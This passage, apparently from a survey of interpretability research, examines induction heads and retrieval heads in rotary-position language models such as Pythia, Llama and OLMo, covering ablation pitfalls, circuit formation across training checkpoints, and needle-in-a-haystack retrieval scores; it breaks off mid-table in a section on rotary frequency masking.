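A low baseline can make an ablation's effect look larger than it is. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion). Each test sequence consisted of random tokens with one pair, A and B, followed later by A again, and the model had to predict B. Three heads accounted for 94% of the effect in Pythia 1B. But the intact models ranked B first only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% of the time, respectively. A fall from about 4% to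 zero is a 100% relative drop, but we can infer little from it about how well the model would copy a longer repeated passage, where it has more evidence that the text is repeating.

### Token induction and concept induction

A model can also repeat a text without copying it token by token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes *token induction heads*, which copy the next token, from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The heads were identified by copying each head's output from a prompt containing a repetition into one without it, and measuring which token became more likely. A token head raises the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence. A concept head raises the probability of the second token of a multi-token word before the model has produced the first, which suggests that the head carries information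 about the whole word.

The rankings overlap little, and the heads attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues then gave the model lists of ten words and had it produce a matching list of copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads of one kind with averages from ordinary documents:

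| Task for Llama-2-7B | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate words into English | Survives | Gets worse |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Survives | Gets worse |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads ablated, about 3% of its heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list expression. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed much the same division overall, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B.

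Given these results, random tokens are the best test of the original circuit in rotary models. A model that can still repeat meaningful text after an ablation may have lost its token induction heads, with its concept heads compensating. Concept heads may also need different information from earlier layers. Suppose the word before "windowpane" is "the". A previous-token head records "preceded by the" at "window", but not at "ane", two tokens later. A concept head could find "ane" by matching "the" only if another component carried that information to "ane". Feucht and colleagues did not trace this step.

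### Redundancy and the choice of replacement

Removing one head measures how much the model loses while every other head stays in place. Olsson and colleagues call this a marginal effect, and it is one reason they regard their ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive. Removing heads one at a time can make each look unimportant when several do the same job. Suppose three previous-token heads each add 5 to an induction head's attention score for the correct position, and 1,000 other positions score zero. The correct position receives 99.97% of the attention. Removing one previous-token head still leaves 96%, but removing two leaves only 13%.

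*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examines heads that affect whether a model doing arithmetic copies its final answer from its written working. In Qwen, accuracy dropped sharply only after about 14 or 15 heads had been ablated. Llama depended on a more localised set of heads in layers 10 to 15. Not all of these are induction heads, but the contrast shows that ablating the same number of heads can be enough to reveal an effect in one model but not in another.

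Removing many heads can also change what a model does rather than just make it fail. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether models that see a word from an earlier list continue with the word that followed it. Removing 100 induction heads substantially weakened this tendency in the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B became more likely to repeat the same word. Removing random heads made every model except base Gemma more likely to continue the list.

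The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zeroing removes everything the head writes, including any constant part that later layers rely on. Replacing the output with its average removes only the variation, which is why averaging an MLP's output spared the previous-token pattern in the model from Fittschen and colleagues. In Gemma, *The Readout Shortcut* finds that zeroing one head, 14.4, caused a drop of 19.4 percentage points, but when averages replaced the outputs, the heads mattered as a group. But an average depends on the text used to compute it, and one computed from ordinary documents may be unusual in a prompt of random letters.

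Zeroing a head's coordinates after the output projection instead of before it is a mistake that can make an ablation almost meaningless. Before the projection, each head has its own block of coordinates, so zeroing that block removes the head. The projection mixes all the heads together, so zeroing a block afterwards removes a small part of each one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task and finds almost no correlation between their results (0.057).

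Researchers can remove directions from the residual stream instead of choosing individual heads to ablate. Wang combined composition scores from all heads to find two dimensions in each of six models, up to Pythia-6.9B in size. Deleting these dimensions removed 82–96% of the models' induction ability. Two dimensions are far too few to identify tens of thousands of tokens precisely, so they are unlikely to carry the previous-token marks. They might instead contain a signal that many heads share, such as the constant direction that rotary previous-token heads use. Measuring the previous-token pattern before and after the deletion would show whether they do.

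### Dependence after training and necessity during training

If ablating a component severely harms a trained model, the model depends on that component, but it may have been able to learn the task without it. Removing the sine terms from head 5.2 in Pythia-410m raised the induction loss more than fourfold. Li's two-layer models, however, could adapt during training, and they learned induction under a penalty that kept the sine terms close to zero.

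Li therefore separates three claims: that a trained model depends on a component, that training finds a solution with the component faster than one without it, and that no solution exists without it. The ablations of Pythia and Llama support only the first. Testing the others at this scale would require retraining the models with the sine terms suppressed. Ablating a finished model also cannot detect a head that helped the circuit form but later lost its role, because removing it would then have little effect.

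## Formation of the circuit across training checkpoints

The weights of a finished model do not show whether the previous-token head formed before the induction head, which other heads once did the same job, or whether a pattern in the weights appeared before the behaviour that accompanies it. Answering these questions requires checkpoints from early in training, which few developers release. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the first public checkpoint of OLMo comes after about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads form.

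Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step processes 2.1 million tokens. There is no checkpoint between step 512, at 1.1 billion tokens, and step 1,000, at 2.1 billion.

### The order in which the parts appear

Li followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 checkpoints each. At every checkpoint, Li measured the heads' attention patterns, the model's gain from seeing a random sequence a second time, and the K-composition between the eventual previous-token head and the induction heads. Li also tracked the share of each head's rotary content that lies in the rotary phase, the sine part of the score. The two models gave almost the same results:

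| Checkpoint | Tokens seen | Previous-token attention | Rank of the head's phase share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 256 | 0.5 billion | 0.01 | No higher than chance |
| Step 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.37 | 3rd–4th percentile |
| Step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.95 | 90th–99th percentile |

Li found no trace of the circuit in checkpoints up to about 0.5 billion tokens. K-composition was at its baseline, and the query-key matrices looked random. Previous-token attention rose first. Induction, the gain from repetition and K-composition then rose in the same window, between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. This timing fits the two-head account but supports it only modestly, because a model learns many other things in the same few billion tokens.

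The heads then specialised slowly over the rest of training. The typical head's query-key matrix became less rotational only during this period, so the contrast that Li found between previous-token heads and other heads in fully trained rotary models developed mostly after the circuit was working. The previous-token head's phase share kept growing, but only from 0.500 to 0.578.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured previous-token attention on English stories in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed in their random seeds. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, and a single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, this attention began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached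 a higher peak. Trott measured only attention, so these results don't show what the heads contribute to predictions.

### Why the previous-token head could not be picked out in advance

Li identified the previous-token head at the final checkpoint and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. Before the circuit formed, none of Li's weight measures distinguished this head from the others. At step 512, its rotary phase share ranked near the bottom of its model, so selecting the heads with the highest share would have missed it.

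The low rank is surprising because the same head already gave 37% of its attention to the previous token. If only a few directions in the query-key matrix produce the attention pattern, as may be the case in finished heads, the pattern could become visible before a measure of the whole matrix changed. Li concludes only that neither the pattern nor the measure leads the other at the available resolution.

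Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so the architecture does not determine which of them becomes a previous-token head. Trott found that even the layer varied across training runs of Pythia-14M, with the strongest previous-token heads forming in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The starting weights, the order of the training data, or both must therefore influence where these heads form.

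Starting weights seem to influence which heads become induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with Pythia's architecture and settings. They took the output of layer 4 at step 5,000, when that layer contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five at the end of training.

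A score of 0.122 is far below that of a working induction head, but it suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency to match previous-token marks, which becomes visible once the marks exist. Li applied the weight measures to each head separately, so they would have missed such a tendency. Nobody has reported a comparable test for previous-token heads.

### Heads change roles while the algorithm remains

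A circuit can also persist while the heads that implement it change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Soon afterwards, the models could complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task uses both induction heads and heads that raise the probability of the next item in a sequence.

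The heads in these circuits kept changing. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main head for continuing sequences, lost that behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In the fully trained Pythia-160m, induction heads detect the repeated name, a second group of heads uses this to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the other name. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints. The contributions generally stayed above 50%, and the heads that directly determined the answer accounted for more than 70%. Models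 of up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the larger ones also used heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

The test for the final algorithm covered only checkpoints after all its types of head had appeared, so it could not detect a different algorithm used earlier. It also started from the induction heads' output and did not trace their keys back to previous-token heads. Evidence that K-composition itself persists is therefore less direct and comes from the link that Li found in the fully trained Pythia-410m.

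Induction heads appear to be less stable than previous-token heads. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80%. Many such heads peaked early and then declined, so a survey of the finished model would undercount the heads that had once performed induction strongly.

### Training without credit for copying

Checkpoints can show that two abilities appear together, but not that one depends on the other. Şahin and colleagues tested for dependence by changing the training loss, in a method they call HAPAX. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats a pair from earlier in the same context, HAPAX leaves the second token of the repeat out of the loss. For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, the loss excludes the model's prediction of "Dursley" after a later "Mr". The repeated text stays in the input, and the later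 "Mr" still counts towards the loss unless it also completes a repeated pair.

They trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary one on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss:

| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with prefix-matching scores above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Copying random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Returning the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
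| Average over 34 tasks that need new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Removing the same number of tokens at random left copying at 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone does not explain the loss of copying. In two further pairs of runs with different seeds, ordinary training produced eight and nine strong prefix-matching heads, while HAPAX produced one and two.

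The last two rows cover tasks such as giving a country's capital after five examples with other countries. HAPAX models did about as well as ordinary models on the standard prompts. They did better than ordinary models when the examples never contained the correct answer, which suggests that the ordinary models' standard scores came partly from copying answers out of the prompt. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters each showed the same pattern. When the answer was absent, the ordinary model scored 18.4% and the HAPAX model scored 30.3%. Many of these scores are low, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder kinds of in-context learning.

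In the runs with different seeds, the ordinary and HAPAX models both stayed below 3% on these tasks until step 3,000 and then improved together. The ordinary models had formed induction heads well before then, but the HAPAX models had hardly any, which suggests that the new ability did not depend on induction heads.

HAPAX training discourages copying, rather than just leaving it unrewarded, because it removes every case in which copying would have been right but keeps the cases in which it would have been wrong. For example, if "Potter" follows the second "Mr" but not the first, the model still has to predict "Potter". A head that finds the token that followed the earlier occurrence and lowers its probability would therefore reduce the loss. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences,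 compared with two in the ordinary model.

This makes it more impressive that the other abilities survived, but it doesn't show how many induction heads would form if training neither rewarded nor discouraged copying. Some might form anyway, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads could use the information they add. The HAPAX models still had previous-token heads but depended on them less. Removing the top two reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero but did less damage to the HAPAX models.

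Two earlier attempts to suppress induction failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the usual attention pattern on the training text, the model copied random sequences by attending one position away from the usual target. That position would hold information about the token before it, which is the one to copy, and the model may have used this. When they reset any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. As in Li's small models with penalties, the models still learned induction in another way as long as the task rewarded it.

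### Comparison with the 2022 account

The rotary models closely match the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues described. It occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models and occurs between about 1 and 4 billion in Pythia. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens settled at about 0.4 nats in Olsson and colleagues' models. In the additional ordinary runs by Şahin and colleagues, it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, or 3.4 billion tokens, and then settled at 0.42.

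This jump is a good sign that copying has formed, but a poor measure of in-context learning in general. In the HAPAX models, the gap never jumped and eventually became negative, even though these models did learn from examples in the prompt. The ordinary model also showed no sudden change when Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only at positions that induction could not predict.

The similar token counts are also partly a result of how developers set up training. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, 29 of them based on GPT-2 and six of them Pythia models. It predicts the number of training tokens at which prefix matching begins to rise:

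N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives only about 46 million. Model size made no significant difference. The Pythia figure is earlier than the 2 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues report partly because it marks the start of the rise instead of the point at which induction is clearly visible.

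The formula's predictions correlated with observations at 0.986 across models with absolute and rotary positions, so rotation does not seem to cause a large delay. The fit could still hide a moderate one. All six Pythia models use the same batch size and sequence length, and they process more tokens per step than any of the GPT-2 models, so an effect of rotation could be mistaken for an effect of the larger steps. Li's two-layer models, which differed only in position scheme, did show a delay, but nobody has made that comparison on natural text at Pythia's scale.

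Gradual growth of induction heads has also been reported, but not in rotary models. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* that their number and average strength increased over training in GPT-2 models, which use learned absolute positions.

### What spacing and a single model family leave open

Most of the rise in Pythia's previous-token attention happens between steps 512 and 1,000. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it took 50 steps or 400, or how far it preceded the first induction head. They also reveal little about small differences in onset between model sizes. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and released their models, but they did not compare the onset of the two kinds of head at that resolution. Their checkpoints could help determine which kind forms first.

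The evidence lacks other model families, and more checkpoints would not make up for that. The Pythia models share a training recipe, which Şahin and colleagues copied, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to this family. The main concern in generalizing to other rotary models is that Pythia rotates only some of each head's dimensions. Its heads can use the unrotated dimensions to match content, but heads in Llama or Qwen have none. Learning to match on slowly rotating pairs of dimensions instead might take longer or happen in stages. Testing this would require a fully rotated model with public checkpoints from its first few billion tokens.

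## Retrieval heads and their relation to induction heads

Induction tests usually repeat a block of a few dozen random tokens, so the head only has to look back a short way. Long documents are harder because the model may need a fact from thousands of tokens back, and the question may not repeat the words just before that fact. Retrieval heads copy such facts. Researchers identify them with a different test from the one for induction heads, and only a few studies have checked whether the two tests pick out the same heads.

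### The needle test and the retrieval score

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, hides a short statement (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, turned this test of models into a score for heads. At each step of the answer, they credit a head with copying the new token if two conditions hold:

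1. The token that the model generates belongs to the needle.
2. The position that receives the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score is the number of needle tokens that the head copies, divided by the length of the needle. Suppose the needle consists of the four tokens "under the blue pot", and the model repeats them correctly:

| Token generated | Where the head attends most | Copied? |
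|---|---|---|
| under | "under" in the needle | Yes |
| the | "the" elsewhere in the haystack | No, outside the needle |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | Yes |
| pot | "blue" in the needle | No, a different token |

This head scores 2/4, or 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten depths at each length. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. That threshold requires little copying, but the score is strict in another way, because a head that gives the correct token its second-largest weight gets no credit.

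### Head counts and the effect of masking

The first results, released in 2024, covered Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models, all of which use RoPE. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed the threshold, and 45–73% scored exactly zero. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every context. Scores in this version correlated at 0.84 with those in the original Llama-2-7B, so the extra training mostly reused existing retrieval heads. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this isn't evidence of different mechanisms, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

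Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the long-context Llama-2 reduced its needle score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. When Wu and colleagues masked more than 50 heads, about 5% of the total, the scores of the models they tested fell below 50. The models first left out parts of the needle and then, as more heads were masked, gave fluent but false answers. Mistral-7B also became worse at tasks that require looking back at the text, such as answering questions about news articles and reasoning step by step, but not at answering directly from its own knowledge.

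Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the exercise on newer models. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, and only an exact answer counted:

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of heads | Recall after masking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% | Not reported |
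| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% | 1.00 → 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% | 1.00 → 0.00 |

The Qwen masking run used 58 heads because the number of detected heads varies slightly from run to run. Masking the same number of random heads outside the detected set left recall at 1.00 in both models. The masking results are strong evidence that the models depend on the detected heads, but weaker evidence that OLMo-2 lost all ability to retrieve, since getting four of the five characters right also counts as failure. The test measured only passphrase recall, so it does not show how much else the masked model could still do.

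The table shows no evidence that a larger RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Bayram cautions that the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base.

A training experiment also supports the causal role of these heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, masked the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers over those of the masked version. At 128,000 tokens, its average score on a set of long-context tasks rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Training against answers from a version with other heads masked raised it only to 47.2. The retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, while those of the other heads barely changed. Gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B, where retrieval scores are spread over more heads, possibly because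 the unmasked heads could compensate.

### Copying an answer, step by step

Induction heads and retrieval heads both copy from the context, but induction heads are usually described as responding to a repeated token, and retrieval heads to a question about a distant span. Bayram draws the distinction this way and does not claim that the detected heads are induction heads. Wu and colleagues instead stress that their models are larger than those in the 2022 induction paper by Olsson and colleagues, and that their tasks involve factual questions rather than learning from examples. These differences in models and tasks don't show whether the mechanism is the same. The contrast in size is also overstated, since Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

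The retrieval score itself blurs the line. Suppose that the needle is "The secret passphrase is K7Q2X", that the tokenizer splits the code into "K7", "Q2" and "X", and that the model answers with the code alone:

| Current token | Next token | Can simple induction supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "?", at the end of the question | K7 | No, "K7" does not follow an earlier "?" |
| K7 | Q2 | Yes, "Q2" followed the earlier "K7" |
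| Q2 | X | Yes, "X" followed the earlier "Q2" |

Only the first step requires the model to use the question. An ordinary induction head could copy the other two tokens and score 2/3 on the code without using the question. If the model starts its answer with "The secret passphrase is", even the first step becomes a repetition. But "is" will appear many times in a long haystack, so the head would have to match more than one token to find the right copy.

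Both kinds of head sometimes attend mainly to the first token of the text. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads did this when a model invented an answer, and Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads they examined did it when the context held no earlier copy of the current token.

### Evidence of an overlap

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *HeadMem*, which uses retrieval heads to search long documents. They rank heads by how strongly the tokens of a question attend to the answer. The model reads the question separately from the document, and *HeadMem* matches queries to keys *before* rotation. Distance therefore has no direct effect on the match, as if the query-key matrix for offset 0 applied throughout the text.

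The 16 best heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected 2,048 tokens from contexts of 128,000 tokens, and these selections included the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard word-matching method. Masking these heads lowered the model's score on long-context questions far more than masking random heads in the same layers.

Ma and colleagues describe the detected heads as token-matching heads. They also call the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B induction-like, but do not say this of those in Qwen2.5-7B. An induction head must attend to the token after the match, so a token-matching head that attends to the match itself is not an induction head. Llama's two highest-ranked heads are in layer 2, counting from zero, so any previous-token marks they read must come from layers 0 and 1.

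Ma and colleagues selected heads by their response to a question, so their result does not show how much heads selected by the original copy score overlap with induction heads. That overlap might well be larger, because a head can get most of the copy score through ordinary induction. A direct test would be to run both the needle test and the random-token test on every head of several models and count the heads that pass both. There is too little published evidence to estimate the overlap in general.

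### Reader heads and the choice of an earlier passage

When a common word such as "the" has appeared hundreds of times, the simple induction rule does not determine which occurrence to copy from. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) studied how heads in Mistral-7B select among occurrences in four novels. Oskin looked for heads whose attention to an earlier copy of the current token best helped predict the model's next token, and selected 16 such "reader heads" on each half of the text. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22.

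Oskin then compared the heads with rules that see only the text. Each rule picks an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The table shows how much each choice improved agreement with the model's own top prediction, beyond a simple word-based predictor, on the two held-out halves:

| How the occurrence is chosen | Gain in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
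| By the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| By the best text-only rule | At most 0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |

One of the text-only rules chooses the occurrence with the longest run of preceding words that matches the current text. It agreed with the heads about half the time. In about a tenth of cases the heads were right and the rule was wrong, and in 78–80% of those, the heads' choice shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, at "to pay the", the heads drew on an earlier "to tell the coach" from the same scene. The heads seem to use information about the scene or the person that matching the last few tokens would miss.

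All 13 heads still attended more strongly where two preceding tokens matched than where only one did. In head 18.0, one matching token raised attention to 21 times the head's average at that distance, and two raised it to 176 times. The disagreements are also a selected sample, because a rule based on long matches tends to miss the cases that have none. Oskin did not measure how often a random earlier occurrence would share no preceding token, so the 78–80% figure alone cannot show how strongly content guides the choice.

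Four of the 13 heads attend more to the earlier copy of the token than to the token after it. A head that attends to "passphrase" in the needle may help locate the right sentence, but another component has to copy the code that follows.

Oskin identifies the reader heads with the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues. The match is plausible because attention to a distant needle also peaks at layer 15, but this evidence is indirect. The analysis used windows of only 2,048 tokens, did not compare individual heads between the two settings, and did not ablate any of them.

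Retrieval from far back seems to depend heavily on exact words. When a question used the exact word for a planted item, Mistral-7B found the item about 90% of the time from 32,000 tokens away. Questions that only described the item worked about 95% of the time near the front of the window, but at most 16% of the time at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. Concept induction heads, which copy meanings, apparently do not make up for a missing word at that distance. Over shorter distances, retrieval heads can do more than match words. In Ma and colleagues' tests at 8,000 tokens, they beat BM25, a word-matching method, by 24 points when the question and the planted item shared no words.

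### Heads that respond to the question

The copy score misses a head that finds the right passage but attends to a different token from the one the model generates. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score attention from the question instead. For head h, with question q and relevant passage D,

score(h) = (1/|q|) Σ (attention from t to d), summed over t in q and d in D.

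If a head's attention to the passage from the four tokens of a question is 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, its score is the average, 0.2. The measure uses the whole attention weight and does not require the head to copy anything. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads using 70 realistic questions about long conversations.

In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 heads that ranked highest by this score almost destroyed performance on the needle test. Masking the 32 that ranked highest by the copy score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test itself. The step-by-step example suggests a reason. Many induction heads may be able to continue a code once it has begun, but the model must find the needle before it can begin. Heads that connect the question to the needle could therefore be harder to replace than heads that copy the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

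A model can fail even when its heads find the right passage. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of links and asked it to follow a path through them. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but its share of attention fell sharply. The growing number of competing links diluted its weight, as one would expect with softmax. Strengthening attention to the tokens that these heads ranked highly improved the model's results on several long-context tasks without any training.

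### How much the set depends on the detector

Studies that use the term "retrieval heads" may be describing largely different heads in the same model. The table compares sets of equal size. Bayram reports the overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of J in this sense means that each set shares 2J/(1 + J) of its heads with the other, which is the figure shown:

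| Model | Detectors compared | Heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 | Copy score and attention from the question | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 64 | The same | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bayram's detector and a copy score | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same | 36%, and 25% in another run |
| Mistral-7B | The same | 53% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues. Two random sets of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share one head on average, whereas the detectors' top-32 sets share eight, so the detectors pick up something in common. But a study of only the top 32 heads would cover a mostly different set depending on the detector.

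Bayram's detector checks whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle just before the answer starts. It therefore tests the step that simple induction cannot perform, while a copy score also covers the later tokens. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. It may also help explain why Qwen2.5 kept 58% of its recall after masking, if the detector missed some of the heads the model uses.

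Similar counts can hide this problem. Bayram finds 47 to 51 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Ma and Okazaki, using the copy score, find 40 in its instruction-tuned version, but these may not be the same heads. The counts also depend on the chosen threshold. Ma and Okazaki used 0.1 for Llama but 0.05 for Qwen3-8B, where 79 heads passed.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies the copy test at each step separately and finds that the active heads change as the model writes, which an average over the answer can hide even when the detector stays the same. At a given step, other heads cannot replace the active ones. The term "retrieval heads" also has another use. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to part of a circuit that completes abstract patterns. Its finding that these heads are largely separate from "symbolic induction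 heads" is therefore weak evidence about heads that copy needles.

### Head counts during OLMo-2's training

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 public checkpoints from OLMo-2's main training stage, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly.

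The released model does not fit this account, because it has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads by the same general method. Bayram attributes smaller differences between runs to the text lengths and thresholds used, but the list of runs omits the checkpoints, and the paper does not explain the much larger gap. Training after the main stage may have reduced the number, or the checkpoint runs may have differed in some setting that the paper does not record. Running the detector on both the last main-stage checkpoint and the released model, with identical prompts, would help decide between these explanations.

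There are other reasons to doubt that the jump marks when the mechanism formed. A count of 449 would be 44% of the model's heads, far more than in any finished model in these studies. The count fell to 112 at step 700,000 and then recovered, which is hard to reconcile with a stable set of several hundred specialised heads. With a threshold of 0.1, a modest shift in where many heads attend could move them above it at the same time. The checkpoint analysis also did not measure recall, so there is no evidence that retrieval improved when the count rose.

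The roughly 100 heads at the earliest checkpoints may be more informative. The released model needs no more than that, since masking its 87 detected heads eliminated recall. If the early heads already worked the same way, retrieval formed before 84 billion tokens, too early for these checkpoints to show. That would be compatible with retrieval heads developing from induction heads, which appear in Pythia within the first few billion tokens. However, no study has tracked both retrieval and induction scores in the same heads through training.

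## Rotary frequencies that long-distance copying depends on

Two studies deleted some rotary frequencies from retrieval heads and kept the rest. In both, models could still copy from far back without the fastest-rotating dimensions but did much worse without the slowest. This method tests which part of the attention score a head uses to find distant text, whereas removing the whole head can only show that the model needs it.

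### Masking the fastest and slowest dimensions

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) predict that a head that looks far back should learn to make little use of its fast-rotating dimensions, because matching content on them gets harder with distance.

The first test used a single attention head that learned a set of queries, keys and values and had to return the right value from a random subset. With RoPE, the head gave its fast-rotating dimensions small weights, and removing those dimensions hardly changed the loss. This pattern did not appear without RoPE.

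They then gave three released models 20 documents and a question that only one document answered. In heads that attended strongly from the question to the documents, they masked 16 or 32 of the 128 dimensions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over answers in the first, tenth and last documents:

| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
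| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In two of the models, masking did more damage when the answer was farther from the question. With its 16 slowest dimensions masked, Llama answered 13.8% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first document, but 52.0% when it was in the last, right before the question. OLMo-2 showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Over short distances, somewhat faster pairs also turn little enough that they can match content. At Llama's base of 500,000, for example, the 33rd of 64 pairs turns only 0.14 radians over 100 tokens. Qwen scored about 20% wherever the answer was, so its faster pairs apparently could not compensate even when the answer was close to the question.

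Chiang and Yogatama number dimensions from fastest to slowest, whereas these models store the two members of each pair in different halves of the vector. Even if the two orders were mixed up, the contrast between fast and slow dimensions would still hold, because the first 16 stored dimensions belong to the 16 fastest pairs and the last 16 to the 16 slowest, one from each pair. A bigger limitation is that the masking test did not include random dimensions or other heads as controls.

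### Frequency patching in five models

Bayram added both controls, using the passphrase test described earlier. In OLMo-2-7B, Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in each of the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads at once, with the passphrase halfway through a 4,096-token text:

| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
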